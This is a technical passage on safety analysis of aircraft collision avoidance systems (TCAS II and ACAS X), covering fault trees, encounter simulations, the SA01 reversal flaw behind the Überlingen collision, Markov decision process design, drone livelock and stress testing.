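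*Modeling Cascading Driver Interventions in Partially Automated Traffic* (2025) uses a semi-Markov model of cars that switch between automated and manual driving. A car's switching rates can depend on whether a person is driving the vehicle ahead. The model also includes a lockout period, during which the car stays in automated mode while it checks that its driver is ready. If the switching rates do not depend on the vehicle ahead, the equations reduce to those of an ordinary Markov model.

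A stripped-down version shows what the dependence can do. Let h be the share of cars under manual control, a the rate at which drivers switch the automation back on, b the rate at which they take over for their own reasons, and c the extra rate at which they take over when the car ahead is under manual control. If the cars are well mixed, then

dh/dt = (1 − h)(b + ch) − ah

Suppose drivers return to automation after a minute on average (a = 1 per minute) and take over for their own reasons once in 100 minutes (b = 0.01). With c = 0, about 1 per cent of the cars are under manual control at any time. With c = 0.5, it is about 2 per cent. With c = 2, it is about 50 per cent, even though no sensor has failed and every driver is acting reasonably, because each takeover sets off more than one other before it ends.

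A Markov model can therefore represent this kind of emergent behaviour with only one equation. The difficulty is estimating c, which describes how people respond to one another and so can't be learned from a single car's failure data. A manufacturer could estimate it in a driving simulator or from early partially automated traffic, but only after someone suspects that takeovers might spread.

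## TCAS II: a fault tree joined to a simulation of aircraft encounters

Since the early 1980s, aviation engineers have studied how machines react to one another when two aircraft are on course to collide. The last automatic defence against such a collision is TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It works well only if two computers and two crews take compatible actions within about half a minute. The accepted way to assess it joins a fault tree to a simulation, because each covers something the other handles badly.

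### What TCAS II does

A TCAS unit continually interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft to find their distance and altitude. When another aircraft gets too close, the crew first receives a traffic advisory, which helps them look for it. If the danger persists, they receive a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend", which concerns only vertical movement. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate over a data link so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

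Because crews fly the manoeuvres themselves, the designers had to assume a standard pilot response. The standard pilot starts to respond after 5 seconds and accelerates at 0.25 g until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. The unit uses this response to predict where its own aircraft will be. Real pilots' responses vary a good deal. *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1* (Chabert and Drévillon, 2008), a study for the European air navigation organisation EUROCONTROL, reports that crews in European airspace follow only about 80 per cent of resolution advisories.

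### A tree outside and a simulation inside

The top event in these studies is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. At that distance only luck prevents a collision, and analysts generally reckon that one near collision in ten is a real one. Kuchar, in *Safety Analysis Methodology for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Collision Avoidance Systems*, describes the method, which works roughly as follows:

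1. Analysts take thousands of hours of radar recordings, pick out the close encounters and turn them into an encounter model, a set of probability distributions for speeds, headings, miss distances and manoeuvres. The European model draws 30 such values for each encounter. (If TCAS influenced a recorded encounter, the analysts first have to work out how the aircraft would have flown without it.)
2. They build a fault tree for the conditions of an encounter and give each condition a probability. Conditions include the weather, the other aircraft's equipment, a failed display and a crew that responds slowly or not at all.
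3. For each combination of conditions, they simulate a very large number of encounters, often a million or more. Every encounter runs twice from the same starting point, once with TCAS and once without.
4. They put the simulated probabilities back into the tree, which weights each one by how common its conditions are:

P(near collision) = Σ P(near collision | situation) × P(situation)

The main result is the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 5 per cent means a net reduction of 95 per cent in near collisions. The reduction is net because TCAS also induces a few near collisions between aircraft that would otherwise have missed each other.

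EUROCONTROL's fault tree covers 51 diagrams and has 61 event probabilities. Simulations of the European encounter model gave risk ratios of 3 to 4 per cent when both aircraft had TCAS, nothing had failed and both pilots responded in the standard way. The ratio rose to 27.2 per cent when the European analysts used the tree to add realistic equipment, failures, pilot responses and the chance of seeing the other aircraft. Most of the remaining risk therefore came from conditions outside the ideal case.

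The division of labour also makes sensitivity analysis cheap, since an analyst can change a probability in the tree without running the simulations again. A small calculation shows how. In 2006 Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, published risk ratios of 2.0 per cent when both crews respond and 23.1 per cent when only one does. If neither responds, TCAS might as well be absent and the ratio is 100 per cent. Let p be the chance that a given crew responds, and suppose that the two crews decide independently. The overall risk ratio is then

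p² × 2.0% + 2p(1 − p) × 23.1% + (1 − p)² × 100%

| Crews that respond | Overall risk ratio |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% |
| 99% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 6.8% |
| 80% | 12.7% |

Each row takes a few seconds of arithmetic and no new simulation. The risk at the response rate seen in Europe is six times the risk with perfect crews.

### Moving the pilots' eyes into the simulation

By 2004 the fault tree had become unwieldy. The 1983 version needed only 15 input probabilities, compared with 61 in the European one, according to Kuchar (2004) in *Modifications to ACAS Safety Study Methods for Remotely Piloted Vehicles (RPVs)*. The tree had grown partly because analysts used it to model things that change during an encounter, to keep the simulation fast. Kuchar worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which was preparing to assess TCAS on Global Hawk, a large US Air Force drone. He proposed moving everything dynamic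 into the simulation and keeping in the tree only what stays constant during an encounter, which lasts about a minute, such as the weather and the equipment on board.

Visual acquisition, meaning that a pilot spots the other aircraft, shows why. The European tree used one probability for it, whatever the geometry. But a pilot's chance of spotting an aircraft in a short interval is roughly proportional to

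βA / r²

where A is the visible area of the other aircraft, r is its distance, and β depends on visibility, on how many pilots are looking and on whether an advisory has told them where to look. Halving the distance quadruples the chance. The order of events matters too, because a traffic advisory that comes before the search makes the search more effective. A static tree can't follow any of this from second to second. It would also have needed substantial changes for Global Hawk, which has no pilot on board to look out.

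The drawback is that an analyst who wants to vary how well pilots see must now run the simulations again. Kuchar considered this acceptable because computers had become more than a hundred times faster since the 1980s. He also suggested first running the new simulation with the tree's old fixed probabilities to confirm that it reproduces the old results, and only then adding the better model.

A crew's response time can greatly affect how close two aircraft come. In one encounter that Kuchar simulated, the aircraft would have passed about 700 feet apart vertically without TCAS. With TCAS and a 5-second response from both crews, the separation grew to 780 feet. When one crew took 10 seconds instead, both TCAS units began switching between "climb" and "descend", and the separation shrank to 50 feet. Kuchar chose this encounter to illustrate the problem and doesn't expect it to be common. A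 probability of "slow response" in a fault tree would hide this interaction, because nothing in the tree connects one crew's delay to the advice the other crew receives.

Analysts can recover some of the lost speed. Thipphavong, in *Accelerated Monte Carlo Simulation for Safety Analysis of the Advanced Airspace Concept*, studied a proposed ground system that would keep aircraft apart automatically, with TCAS as a backup. He used fault-tree reasoning to find five ways all the layers could fail together, then estimated each one with small simulations that started from the results of earlier ones. This cut the running time from 15.7 hours to about one hour and changed the estimated probability of a near collision by only 11 per cent. More than 90 per cent of that probability came from cases where the system could not locate one of the aircraft.

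However, Thipphavong also assumed that the crew correctly carries out any safe instruction that reaches an aircraft. The designers of TCAS had made a similar assumption, with serious consequences.

### When a crew flies the wrong way

Sometimes the first advisory turns out to be wrong, usually because one crew is not following it. TCAS can then reverse it, changing "descend" to "climb" for one aircraft and "climb" to "descend" for the other. Version 7, completed in 2000, was the first to allow this between two TCAS-equipped aircraft. A flaw in its reversal logic became known as safety issue SA01.

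The typical case begins with two aircraft converging at the same altitude. A controller notices late and tells one of them to descend. At about the same moment, TCAS advises that crew to climb and the other crew to descend. If the first crew obeys the controller and the second obeys TCAS, both aircraft go down together. A prompt reversal would send the second aircraft up and solve the problem. Chabert (2004), in *SIR Final Report*, a EUROCONTROL study of the flaw, identifies three rules that could block or delay it:

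- Before reversing, a unit calculated whether the current advisory would work, always on the assumption that its own crew was following it. On the aircraft that was descending against a "climb" advisory, the calculation showed a climb that wasn't happening.
- A unit could change "descend" to "climb" only if its own aircraft was already at least 100 feet above the other. Two aircraft descending side by side may never meet this condition.
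- Only the aircraft with the lower transponder address could start a reversal. If the other unit was the one that detected the need, it had to wait.

EUROCONTROL's analysts found the problem in early 2000 by simulating realistic encounters, including one with a late instruction from a controller. They had drafted a correction by the end of that year. A similar weakness in the previous version, in encounters with an aircraft that had no TCAS, was already known in 1995.

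In January 2001 two airliners nearly collided over Japan, and people were injured. In July 2001, over Belgium, one crew climbed past its assigned altitude and then descended despite a "climb" advisory, while the other crew was following a "descend" advisory. When Chabert's team replayed the radar data with version 7, the reversal came one second before the closest approach, too late to help, and the vertical separation was 108 feet.

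On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Chabert and the German accident investigators, in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), give the sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | The Boeing crew receives a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
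| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both crews descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

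For 36 seconds, neither unit reversed its advice. Chabert concludes that TCAS worked as specified but that the reversal logic did not achieve its purpose. The correction would have made a reversal possible.

The BFU names two immediate causes of the accident: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew descended against its TCAS advisory. It also found that the published rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the air navigation company had for years tolerated a single controller working at night while a colleague rested. The failure to reverse fits the definition of emergent behaviour better than the controller's mistake does. It came from the combination of a late instruction, a crew that obeyed it and two TCAS units that followed their rules. Bench-testing either unit with a pilot who obeyed its advisories would not have revealed it.

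### Two events in 422,661 flight hours

Zeitlin and colleagues count 12 known incidents from the end of 2000 onwards, eight in Europe, three in the United States and one in Japan. Such events turned up wherever anyone ran a programme to look for them, so the true number was probably higher. To estimate the rate, European analysts used the safety reports of one large airline, which had recorded two events in 14 months. Chabert and Drévillon set out the arithmetic:

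- Rate of events: 2 ÷ 422,661 flight hours = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour
- Chance that an event ends in a collision: (100 ÷ 223) × (500 ÷ 4,860) × 0.1 = 0.0046
- Rate of collisions: 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.0046 = 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour

With 12.5 million flight hours a year over Europe, that is one collision about every four years.

The middle line is the crudest estimate. In eight known events, the aircraft missed each other by an average of 223 feet vertically and 0.8 nautical miles (4,860 feet) horizontally. The analysts divided the limits for a near collision by these averages, treated the results as probabilities, and then applied the usual one in ten. In one of the eight events both distances were zero, so it must be the Überlingen collision.

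The first line has a wide margin of error because it is based on two events. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, a factor of 30. Even if 0.0046 is exactly right, the final result could therefore be anywhere from one collision in 30 years to one every year. The first line also depends on the airline being typical and its crews having reported every event.

The estimate was still precise enough to show that the logic needed correcting. Chabert and Drévillon's comparison with the tolerable rate for catastrophic equipment hazards implies a limit of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and even the bottom of the interval, 2.6 × 10⁻⁹, is above it.

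### Testing the correction

The corrected logic checks whether the aircraft is moving against its own advisory. If it is, the logic projects the aircraft's path from its actual vertical speed rather than from the speed expected if the crew complied. The correction also relaxes the 100-foot rule and adds a test that lets the aircraft with the lower address start a reversal when the other crew disobeys its advisory. To avoid confusing crews, the new tests apply only from 10 seconds after the first advisory until 4 seconds before the closest approach.

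Several teams simulated it. The table gives risk ratios when both aircraft have TCAS, first for version 7 and then for the corrected logic. The ICAO encounters come from a standard International Civil Aviation Organization test set, which doesn't represent any real airspace.

| Team and encounter model | Both crews respond | One crew responds |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE, United States | 2.3% → 2.3% | 9.7% → 8.1% |
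| Lincoln Laboratory, European | 2.0% → 2.0% | 23.1% → 20.2% |
| Lincoln Laboratory, ICAO | 1.0% → 1.0% | 42.2% → 32.0% |
| EUROCONTROL project, European | 2.3% → 2.3% | 19.0% → 16.8% |
| EUROCONTROL project, ICAO | 1.1% → 1.0% | 11.0% → 7.0% |

The correction helps in every simulation when only one crew responds, but makes almost no difference when both do. The absolute figures are much less consistent. For the ICAO encounters with one crew responding, Lincoln Laboratory's ratio for version 7 is nearly four times EUROCONTROL's, which suggests that the simulation settings strongly affect the results.

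Lincoln Laboratory then varied the share of advisories that crews follow, and compared the near collisions that correcting version 7 would prevent with those it would cause. If every crew always complies, the correction is slightly harmful. It causes about 10⁻¹⁰ near collisions per flight hour and prevents about 10⁻¹³. Below about 99 per cent compliance, the correction prevents more near collisions than it causes, and keeping version 7 soon becomes about seven times as risky as changing it.

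A sensitivity study that fixed compliance at 100 per cent could have produced results against the correction even if it varied every other input. Including compliance as an input made the case for the correction clear, because observed response rates were far below 99 per cent.

In the formula for the overall risk ratio, the correction to the software replaces 23.1 with 20.2 per cent, which lowers the result at 80 per cent compliance from 12.7 to 11.7 per cent. Raising compliance to 90 per cent, with no change to the logic, would lower it to 6.8 per cent. Better training would therefore have reduced the risk more than the correction, if training could really raise compliance that far. But the correction works even when a crew makes a mistake.

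The two estimates of how many near collisions the correction would prevent differ widely, though. If there are ten near collisions for every collision, the estimate from operations implies 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ near collisions per flight hour from SA01. Zeitlin and colleagues expect the correction to remove at least half of these, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. In Lincoln Laboratory's comparison, the correction prevents at most 5.2 × 10⁻⁹, about a twentieth as many. The wide interval explains much of the gap but not all of it.

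Part of the explanation may be that, in the simulations, a crew that ignores its advisory continues on the path generated by the encounter model, which is only sometimes in the wrong direction. In reality, the controller sees the same conflict that TCAS detects and intervenes, so a contrary instruction is most likely while an advisory is active. An encounter model that generates manoeuvres independently of the advisory would miss that link and underestimate the danger. The comparison between the two versions could still be right, because the simulations test both on the same encounters.

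The exact crossover is also less certain than the general finding. *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) repeated the comparison with 500,000 encounters from a new model of US airspace and found the upgrade safer at every response rate, including 100 per cent. Version 7.1 contains a second change, to which the paper attributes most of the improvement when both crews respond.

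### Foreseen before it was counted

The second change came about differently, through monitoring. An earlier version of TCAS used the advisory "reduce climb", and some crews heard only "climb". Version 7 replaced this with "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which was no clearer. Over France in 2003, an Airbus climbing at 3,300 feet per minute received an advisory to reduce its climb rate to 1,000. The crew instead increased it to more than 6,000 and overshot their assigned altitude by 1,200 feet. Several airlines later found that crews responded the wrong way to nearly 5 per cent of these advisories. Without monitoring, the problem would have been hard to find, because simulated pilots don't mishear advisories. Version 7.1 uses "level off, level off" instead.

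Analysts found the SA01 flaw before the accidents in Japan and Germany, using the TCAS II logic, recordings of real traffic and a plausible scenario involving a late instruction. Simulations on about 600,000 hours of French radar data had already suggested that crews would need reversals at a rate of 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. But those simulations could only show how often the geometry would arise under an assumed model of pilot behaviour. Only operational experience could show how often real crews would fly against their advisories, and how close the aircraft would then come to each other.

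The fault tree contributed little to the discovery. It already had entries for slow and absent responses, and could be used to show that not following advisories was dangerous. Running a second version of the logic through the same encounters showed that the software accounted for about three percentage points of the 23.1 per cent risk ratio. Without that comparison, an analyst would naturally have blamed the crews for the whole difference between 2.0 and 23.1 per cent.

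The problem took years to fix even after it was known. According to the US business aviation association (NBAA, 2012), aircraft in European airspace had until 1 December 2015 to upgrade from version 7 to version 7.1. This deadline came more than 15 years after the prediction and 13 after Überlingen. Agreeing on a standard and refitting a fleet take a long time, which is a practical reason to look for such interactions before a design is built.

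In *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft*, Zeitlin, Lacher and colleagues (2006) warn that a safety analysis becomes inaccurate if pilots respond less well after certification than the analysts assumed. They also want simulations with three or more aircraft, to check that one avoidance manoeuvre doesn't set off a chain of others nearby. Earlier TCAS studies had estimated the likelihood and severity of such encounters separately.

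Version 7.1 remains in service. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists it among the collision avoidance systems that meet the European mandate, along with members of the newer ACAS X family. The designers of ACAS X computed its advisories from a Markov decision process.

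## ACAS X: collision avoidance computed from a Markov decision process

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS II by hand over many years. The reasons for some of them had since been lost, according to the 2010 Lincoln Laboratory report *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*. Changing the rules was also slow. Version 7.1 contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, 2013).

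In 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on ACAS X, a successor to TCAS II. Its designers specify how likely each movement is and how bad each outcome would be. From these, a computer works out the best advice for every situation, so the designers don't write rules such as "if the other aircraft is above, descend". ACAS Xa, the version intended for large aircraft, gives the same kinds of vertical advisories as TCAS II. ACAS Xu is for drones and can also advise a turn.

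### From a model to a table

The model is a Markov decision process, which means that the choice of action in each state changes the transition probabilities. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a review whose authors include some of the designers, describe its parts. For vertical advice they are:

- **States.** Each state combines the altitude difference between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the previous advisory, and the time τ until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The designers divide the continuous quantities into a finite grid.
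- **Actions.** These are the available advisories, including no advisory.
- **Transition probabilities.** The other aircraft accelerates up or down at random, and the pilot responds to an advisory after a random delay.
- **Costs.** A collision costs a great deal. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory costs much less.

The pilot's delay follows a geometric distribution, the discrete-time counterpart of a constant rate. This assumption is as unrealistic for pilots as it is for drivers taking over a car, but it keeps the model small because the state doesn't need to record how long ago the advisory came.

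The best action in each state comes from the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It equals the immediate cost c plus the cost of the best action a′ in each possible next state s′, weighted by the probability of reaching s′. Q appears on both sides of the equation, but τ always counts down, so the computer can use dynamic programming, starting at τ = 0, where the costs are known, and working backwards one time step at a time.

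In a toy version with only a few states, two aircraft are at the same altitude and on course to collide in 20 seconds. The system can alert the crew or wait, both now and when 10 seconds are left. Each time it waits, the aircraft have a 50 per cent chance of drifting apart by themselves in the next 10 seconds. If it alerts, the crew has a 90 per cent chance of getting clear in time. Once the aircraft have separated, they stay separated. The penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 80 for each alert.

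| Time left | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of alerting | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 | 80 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 180 | Alert |
| 20 seconds | 0.5 × 180 = 90 | 80 + 0.1 × 180 = 98 | Wait |

The second row uses 180 because that is the cost of the best action with 10 seconds left. The best policy is to wait and alert only if the aircraft are still at the same altitude. Under this policy, half of the encounters need no alert and 5 per cent end in a collision. If an alert costs only 10, the best policy is to alert at once, which lowers the collision rate to 1 per cent but gives every crew at least one alert.

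The real tables contain a similar waiting region. When both aircraft are level at nearly the same altitude and there is still time, it is better to wait until it is clear which will end up above the other. Katz and colleagues also show a region just before a collision where the best action is no advisory, because it is too late for a climb or a descent to help.

In flight, ACAS X cannot determine the exact state because its sensors are imperfect. It keeps a weighted set of possible states and averages the table's costs over them. It then adds further costs, for example to discourage a descent near the ground, and selects the action with the lowest total cost. If both aircraft have a collision avoidance system, the one with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends a message such as "do not climb". The other aircraft's system then adds a large cost to incompatible advice, which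 rules it out.

### Why ACAS Xu solves two problems

State explosion limits how much the table can cover. The vertical model has four continuous quantities. The horizontal model has six: the distance between the aircraft, the bearing, the difference in heading, both speeds, and the time until vertical separation is lost. A model of both together would need eight, since it would no longer have to summarise the other dimension as a time. With 20 grid values for each quantity, and ignoring the previous advisory, the numbers of states are:

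- Vertical: 20⁴ = 160,000
- Horizontal: 20⁶ = 64 million
- Both together: 20⁸ = 25.6 billion

The designers judged the combined problem intractable and solved the two separately. Even so, the ACAS Xu tables take up 5 gigabytes, compared with 80 megabytes for ACAS Xa. Stroeve, in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, notes that because the two problems are solved separately, ACAS Xu never computes the best manoeuvre in three dimensions. A gentle climb combined with a slight turn might be better than anything either table recommends.

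### Optimal for the model

Dynamic programming guarantees the lowest expected cost if the model is exactly right and has finitely many states. Real aircraft move continuously, and nobody knows exactly how they and their pilots will behave. Stroeve (2023) points out in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* that nobody knows the right costs in advance either. Proving that a policy is optimal for the model therefore does not show that it is safe in real airspace, which is an empirical question.

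Suppose that crews in the toy version respond in time to 80 per cent of alerts instead of the 90 per cent assumed in the model. Waiting is still the best action at 20 seconds in the stored table, and 10 per cent of encounters end in a collision, twice the predicted rate. Recalculating the table with the correct figure makes alerting the best action at 20 seconds (136 against 140 for waiting) and lowers the collision rate to 4 per cent.

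Pilots' response rates in practice are uncertain. Stroeve cites an analysis of 80,955 encounters around large US airports in which pilots followed 62 per cent of initial "climb" or "descend" advisories, excluding parallel approaches. In a European analysis of 1,176 advisories of all types, pilots ignored or contradicted 10 per cent of the initial ones.

A more important gap for emergent behaviour is that the vertical model assumes the other aircraft moves at random and does not react to the first. The guarantee covers one decision-maker facing this random motion, but not two such systems and their crews reacting to one another, because the designers added coordination after solving the decision process.

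The designers of ACAS X did not rely on optimality alone. Holland and colleagues describe fifteen months of tuning, in which the designers repeatedly computed a table, simulated it, looked for undesirable behaviour and changed the costs. The first of nine versions reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The designers raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of any further reversal infinite.

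All nine versions, including the one with the ten reversals, had a much lower risk ratio than TCAS. The designers therefore could not detect this problem from the main safety measure, and found it by counting reversals and examining individual encounters. By the ninth version, the risk ratio was 1.48 per cent, compared with 3.60 per cent for TCAS, and the number of alerts had at least halved.

This is a good defence of tuning. If nobody can write down the right costs in advance, repeated correction is the only way to find them, and recomputing a table is much quicker than rewriting hundreds of interacting rules. The designers also tested each version on both simulated encounters and more than 100,000 recorded ones. Stroeve objects that repeated tuning can fit a system to the simulations used to judge it, including their simplifications. The final check already uses different encounters, so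 it should also use different models of pilots and sensors.

### Two drones that cannot pass

Stroeve works at NLR, the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, which helped build an agent-based simulator for this kind of check. The simulator runs the actual ACAS algorithms and models each aircraft, sensor and pilot separately.

ACAS Xu also shows the remote pilot, some minutes before a possible conflict, which headings and vertical speeds to avoid to stay "well clear" of other traffic. In one set of experiments on this function, Stroeve simulated pairs of drones flying level at 8,000 feet on straight, crossing courses, at 110 or 130 knots (about 200 or 240 kilometres per hour). Only the drone that had to give way manoeuvred. Its simulated pilot followed the guidance strictly and steered back towards the planned course whenever the guidance allowed.

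| Crossing angle | Speeds | Response delay | Result | Extra distance flown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | Equal | 12 seconds | Passes in front at 2.0 km | 5.1 km |
| 90° | Equal | 1 second | Passes in front at 1.8 km | 3.7 km |
| 45° | Equal | 12 seconds | Never passes; closest distance 1.4 km | No end within the simulation |
| 45° | Manoeuvring drone faster | 12 seconds | Passes in front | 10.6 km |

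In the third case, the drone turns away, turns back, meets the same warning and turns away again. Computer scientists call this livelock, meaning that interacting processes keep changing state without finishing their task. A higher speed resolves it, but shorter delays do not. This is probably because the drone flies almost parallel to the other one after turning away. At equal speeds it cannot get ahead, but if it is 20 knots faster, it gains about 600 metres a minute. Livelock can also occur when both drones manoeuvre, with each repeatedly making the other turn away.

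Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024), in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, describe a simulated encounter in which longer pilot delays prevented livelock. Two drones at 120 knots crossed at 45 degrees, one climbing and the other descending, and both pilots followed horizontal and vertical guidance. With delays of 14.5 seconds, which included time to consult a controller, the drones passed each other. With delays of 4.5 seconds, they entered livelock and flew a combined extra 16 kilometres horizontally before the simulation ended. Random sensor errors broke the livelock in seven runs out of ten.

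No component has failed here, and each drone stays at a safe distance, so a fault tree for collisions would not capture this behaviour. It comes from the combination of guidance, geometry, delay and the pilot's wish to return to course. The decision process's state also lacks a variable for where the drone is going, so there is no penalty for never getting there. Stroeve and colleagues suggest giving such systems the drone's planned route and, if possible, the other aircraft's.

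A human pilot or controller would probably notice the pattern and break it. In an earlier experiment with real remote pilots, compliance with horizontal collision advisories fell from 94 per cent for the first advisory to below 50 per cent from the fourth update onwards. Right-of-way rules would also stop both drones from manoeuvring in some cases. The result is more worrying for a drone whose autopilot follows the guidance automatically, because it would behave much like the simulated pilot.

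### Near misses and wide misses

Stroeve examined how small sensor errors affect collision avoidance for airliners. In one simulated encounter, two aircraft with ACAS Xa are both descending, and only one crew follows the system's advisories. Without sensor errors, the system first advises that crew to maintain its descent and five seconds later to climb, and the aircraft pass 1,376 feet apart vertically. In one run with sensor errors, the second advisory is to descend faster, and the aircraft nearly collide.

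Stroeve found the same pattern in a collection of straight-line encounters in which one crew did not respond and at least one of 20 runs ended in a near collision. The vertical distances form two groups, one below 200 feet and the other around 1,000 feet for TCAS II or 1,300 feet for ACAS Xa. An error of a few dozen feet can change the advice, which then moves the aircraft by hundreds of feet.

Official validation studies have treated altitude errors in a way that misses this. They simulate each encounter once, without errors, and afterwards add a random altitude error to the final separation. If the simulated separation is d feet and the combined error of both altimeters has a standard deviation of 76 feet, the probability that the true separation is under 100 feet is

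Φ((100 − d) / 76) − Φ((−100 − d) / 76)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 81 per cent for d = 0, 9 per cent for d = 200 and 0.004 per cent for d = 400. For d = 1,376 it is practically zero, although the simulation with errors shows that a near collision can happen.

To measure the effect, Stroeve generated encounters that would all be near collisions without an avoidance system. The table gives the number of near collisions that remain per million encounters when both crews respond in the standard way. The first figure in each cell comes from simulating the altitude errors throughout the encounter, and the second comes from adding them afterwards.

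| Flight paths | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | Almost none by either method | Almost none by either method |
| Horizontal turns | 2,070 and 1,960 (5.6% higher) | 66 and 40 (63% higher) |
| Changes of vertical speed | 1,760 and 1,630 (8% higher) | 1,590 and 1,320 (20% higher) |
| Both | 3,860 and 3,650 (5.8% higher) | 4,040 and 3,660 (10% higher) |

The 63 per cent figure represents only 26 additional near collisions per million, fewer than the 110 for TCAS II in the same row, because the underlying risk is very small. The figure is also imprecise, since the 95 per cent interval around the 66 near collisions per million runs from 50 to 82, so the excess could be anywhere from about 25 to 100 per cent. In the other two rows with turns or vertical changes, the risks are larger and the relative error is still about twice as high for ACAS Xa as for TCAS II.

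Stroeve suspects that tuning is responsible. If the designers judged each version by estimates that added altitude errors afterwards, they may have favoured tables that score well by that method. This explanation is plausible but untested. Tuning one table with each method and comparing the two would test it directly.

### What varying one factor at a time misses

Adding the altitude error afterwards assumes that its effect is independent of everything else in the encounter. A sensitivity analysis that changes one input at a time has a similar weakness. In encounters with both turns and vertical changes, the remaining near collisions per million are:

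| Sensor errors in the simulation | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,140 | 1,960 |
| Altitude only | 3,860 | 4,040 |
| Altitude, distance and bearing | 3,930 | 3,430 |

Altitude errors alone double the risk for ACAS Xa, making it slightly higher than the risk for TCAS II. With errors in distance and bearing added, ACAS Xa again has the lower risk. An analyst who studied only altitude errors would therefore rank the two systems incorrectly for this set.

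Testing only the extremes of an input can also mislead. Validation studies normally simulate crews that respond in the standard way or not at all. In another ACAS Xa encounter, the aircraft pass 659 feet apart if both crews respond in the standard way and 450 feet apart if one crew does not respond. In a run where that crew responds slowly, its aircraft starts to follow the old advice just as the system reverses it, and the two aircraft nearly collide.

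The direction of an effect can change too. Shorter delays caused the livelock between two drones, but they helped across the 72 encounters that Stroeve and colleagues simulated without sensor errors. When pilots followed only the well-clear guidance, in both dimensions, the drones failed to stay well clear in 2.8 per cent of encounters with short delays and 9.7 per cent with long ones.

Varying all the inputs together avoids these problems and now takes little computing time. An ordinary eight-core computer simulated 50,000 ACAS Xa encounters in 20 minutes, so running each encounter 20 times with random inputs would take less than seven hours. Computing time is therefore a weak reason to keep adding altitude errors afterwards.

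These simulations can't show which system is safer overall, and Stroeve does not claim that they do. They used a development version of ACAS Xa and a single altitude, and they left out the satellite-based position reports from other aircraft that ACAS Xa can use. The encounter sets were also not weighted by how often each type of encounter occurs. Each set has 50,000 encounters, with speeds and turns drawn evenly from a range. In reality, straight paths are far more common, and both systems handle them almost perfectly when crews respond.

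EUROCONTROL's *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* of 2022 used representative encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. According to Stroeve's summary, it found ACAS Xa 16 to 24 per cent safer than TCAS II when crews follow their advisories and 47 per cent safer when one crew does not. It also found that ACAS Xa issued about 60 per cent fewer advisories. But the study added altitude errors afterwards. If the errors in its estimates resembled those for changes of vertical speed, a measured safety advantage of 20 per cent would be about 11 per cent.

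### Model checking and stress testing

Even thirty billion simulated flight hours are only a sample, whereas probabilistic model checking computes probabilities across a whole model. *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2016) applies this method to a Markov model that combines the flight and ACAS X. For every state, the method gives the probability of a chosen event and the most likely sequence of states leading to that event. In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, von Essen and Giannakopoulou also studied probabilistic verification for ACAS X and found shortcomings in the standard tools.

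Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, used formal proof to determine the relative positions and speeds from which ACAS X's advice is safe under precisely stated assumptions. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, object that existing analyses severely restricted how the other aircraft could manoeuvre, which limits what their guarantees mean in practice. A proof that two drones never collide also doesn't rule out livelock, in which they never get past each other.

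Adaptive stress testing gives up guarantees and searches for likely failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes the method and its use on an ACAS X prototype. It turns the search itself into a Markov decision process, in which the decision-maker is the tester and the actions are the random disturbances in the simulator, such as a sudden change in the other aircraft's vertical speed. The search earns:

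- a large reward if the run ends in a near collision
- a penalty equal to the miss distance if it doesn't
- at every step, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance

Adding logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the search looks for the most probable path to a near collision. The tester only needs to control the simulator's random numbers, which was useful because the ACAS X software came as a compiled program that hid its internal state.

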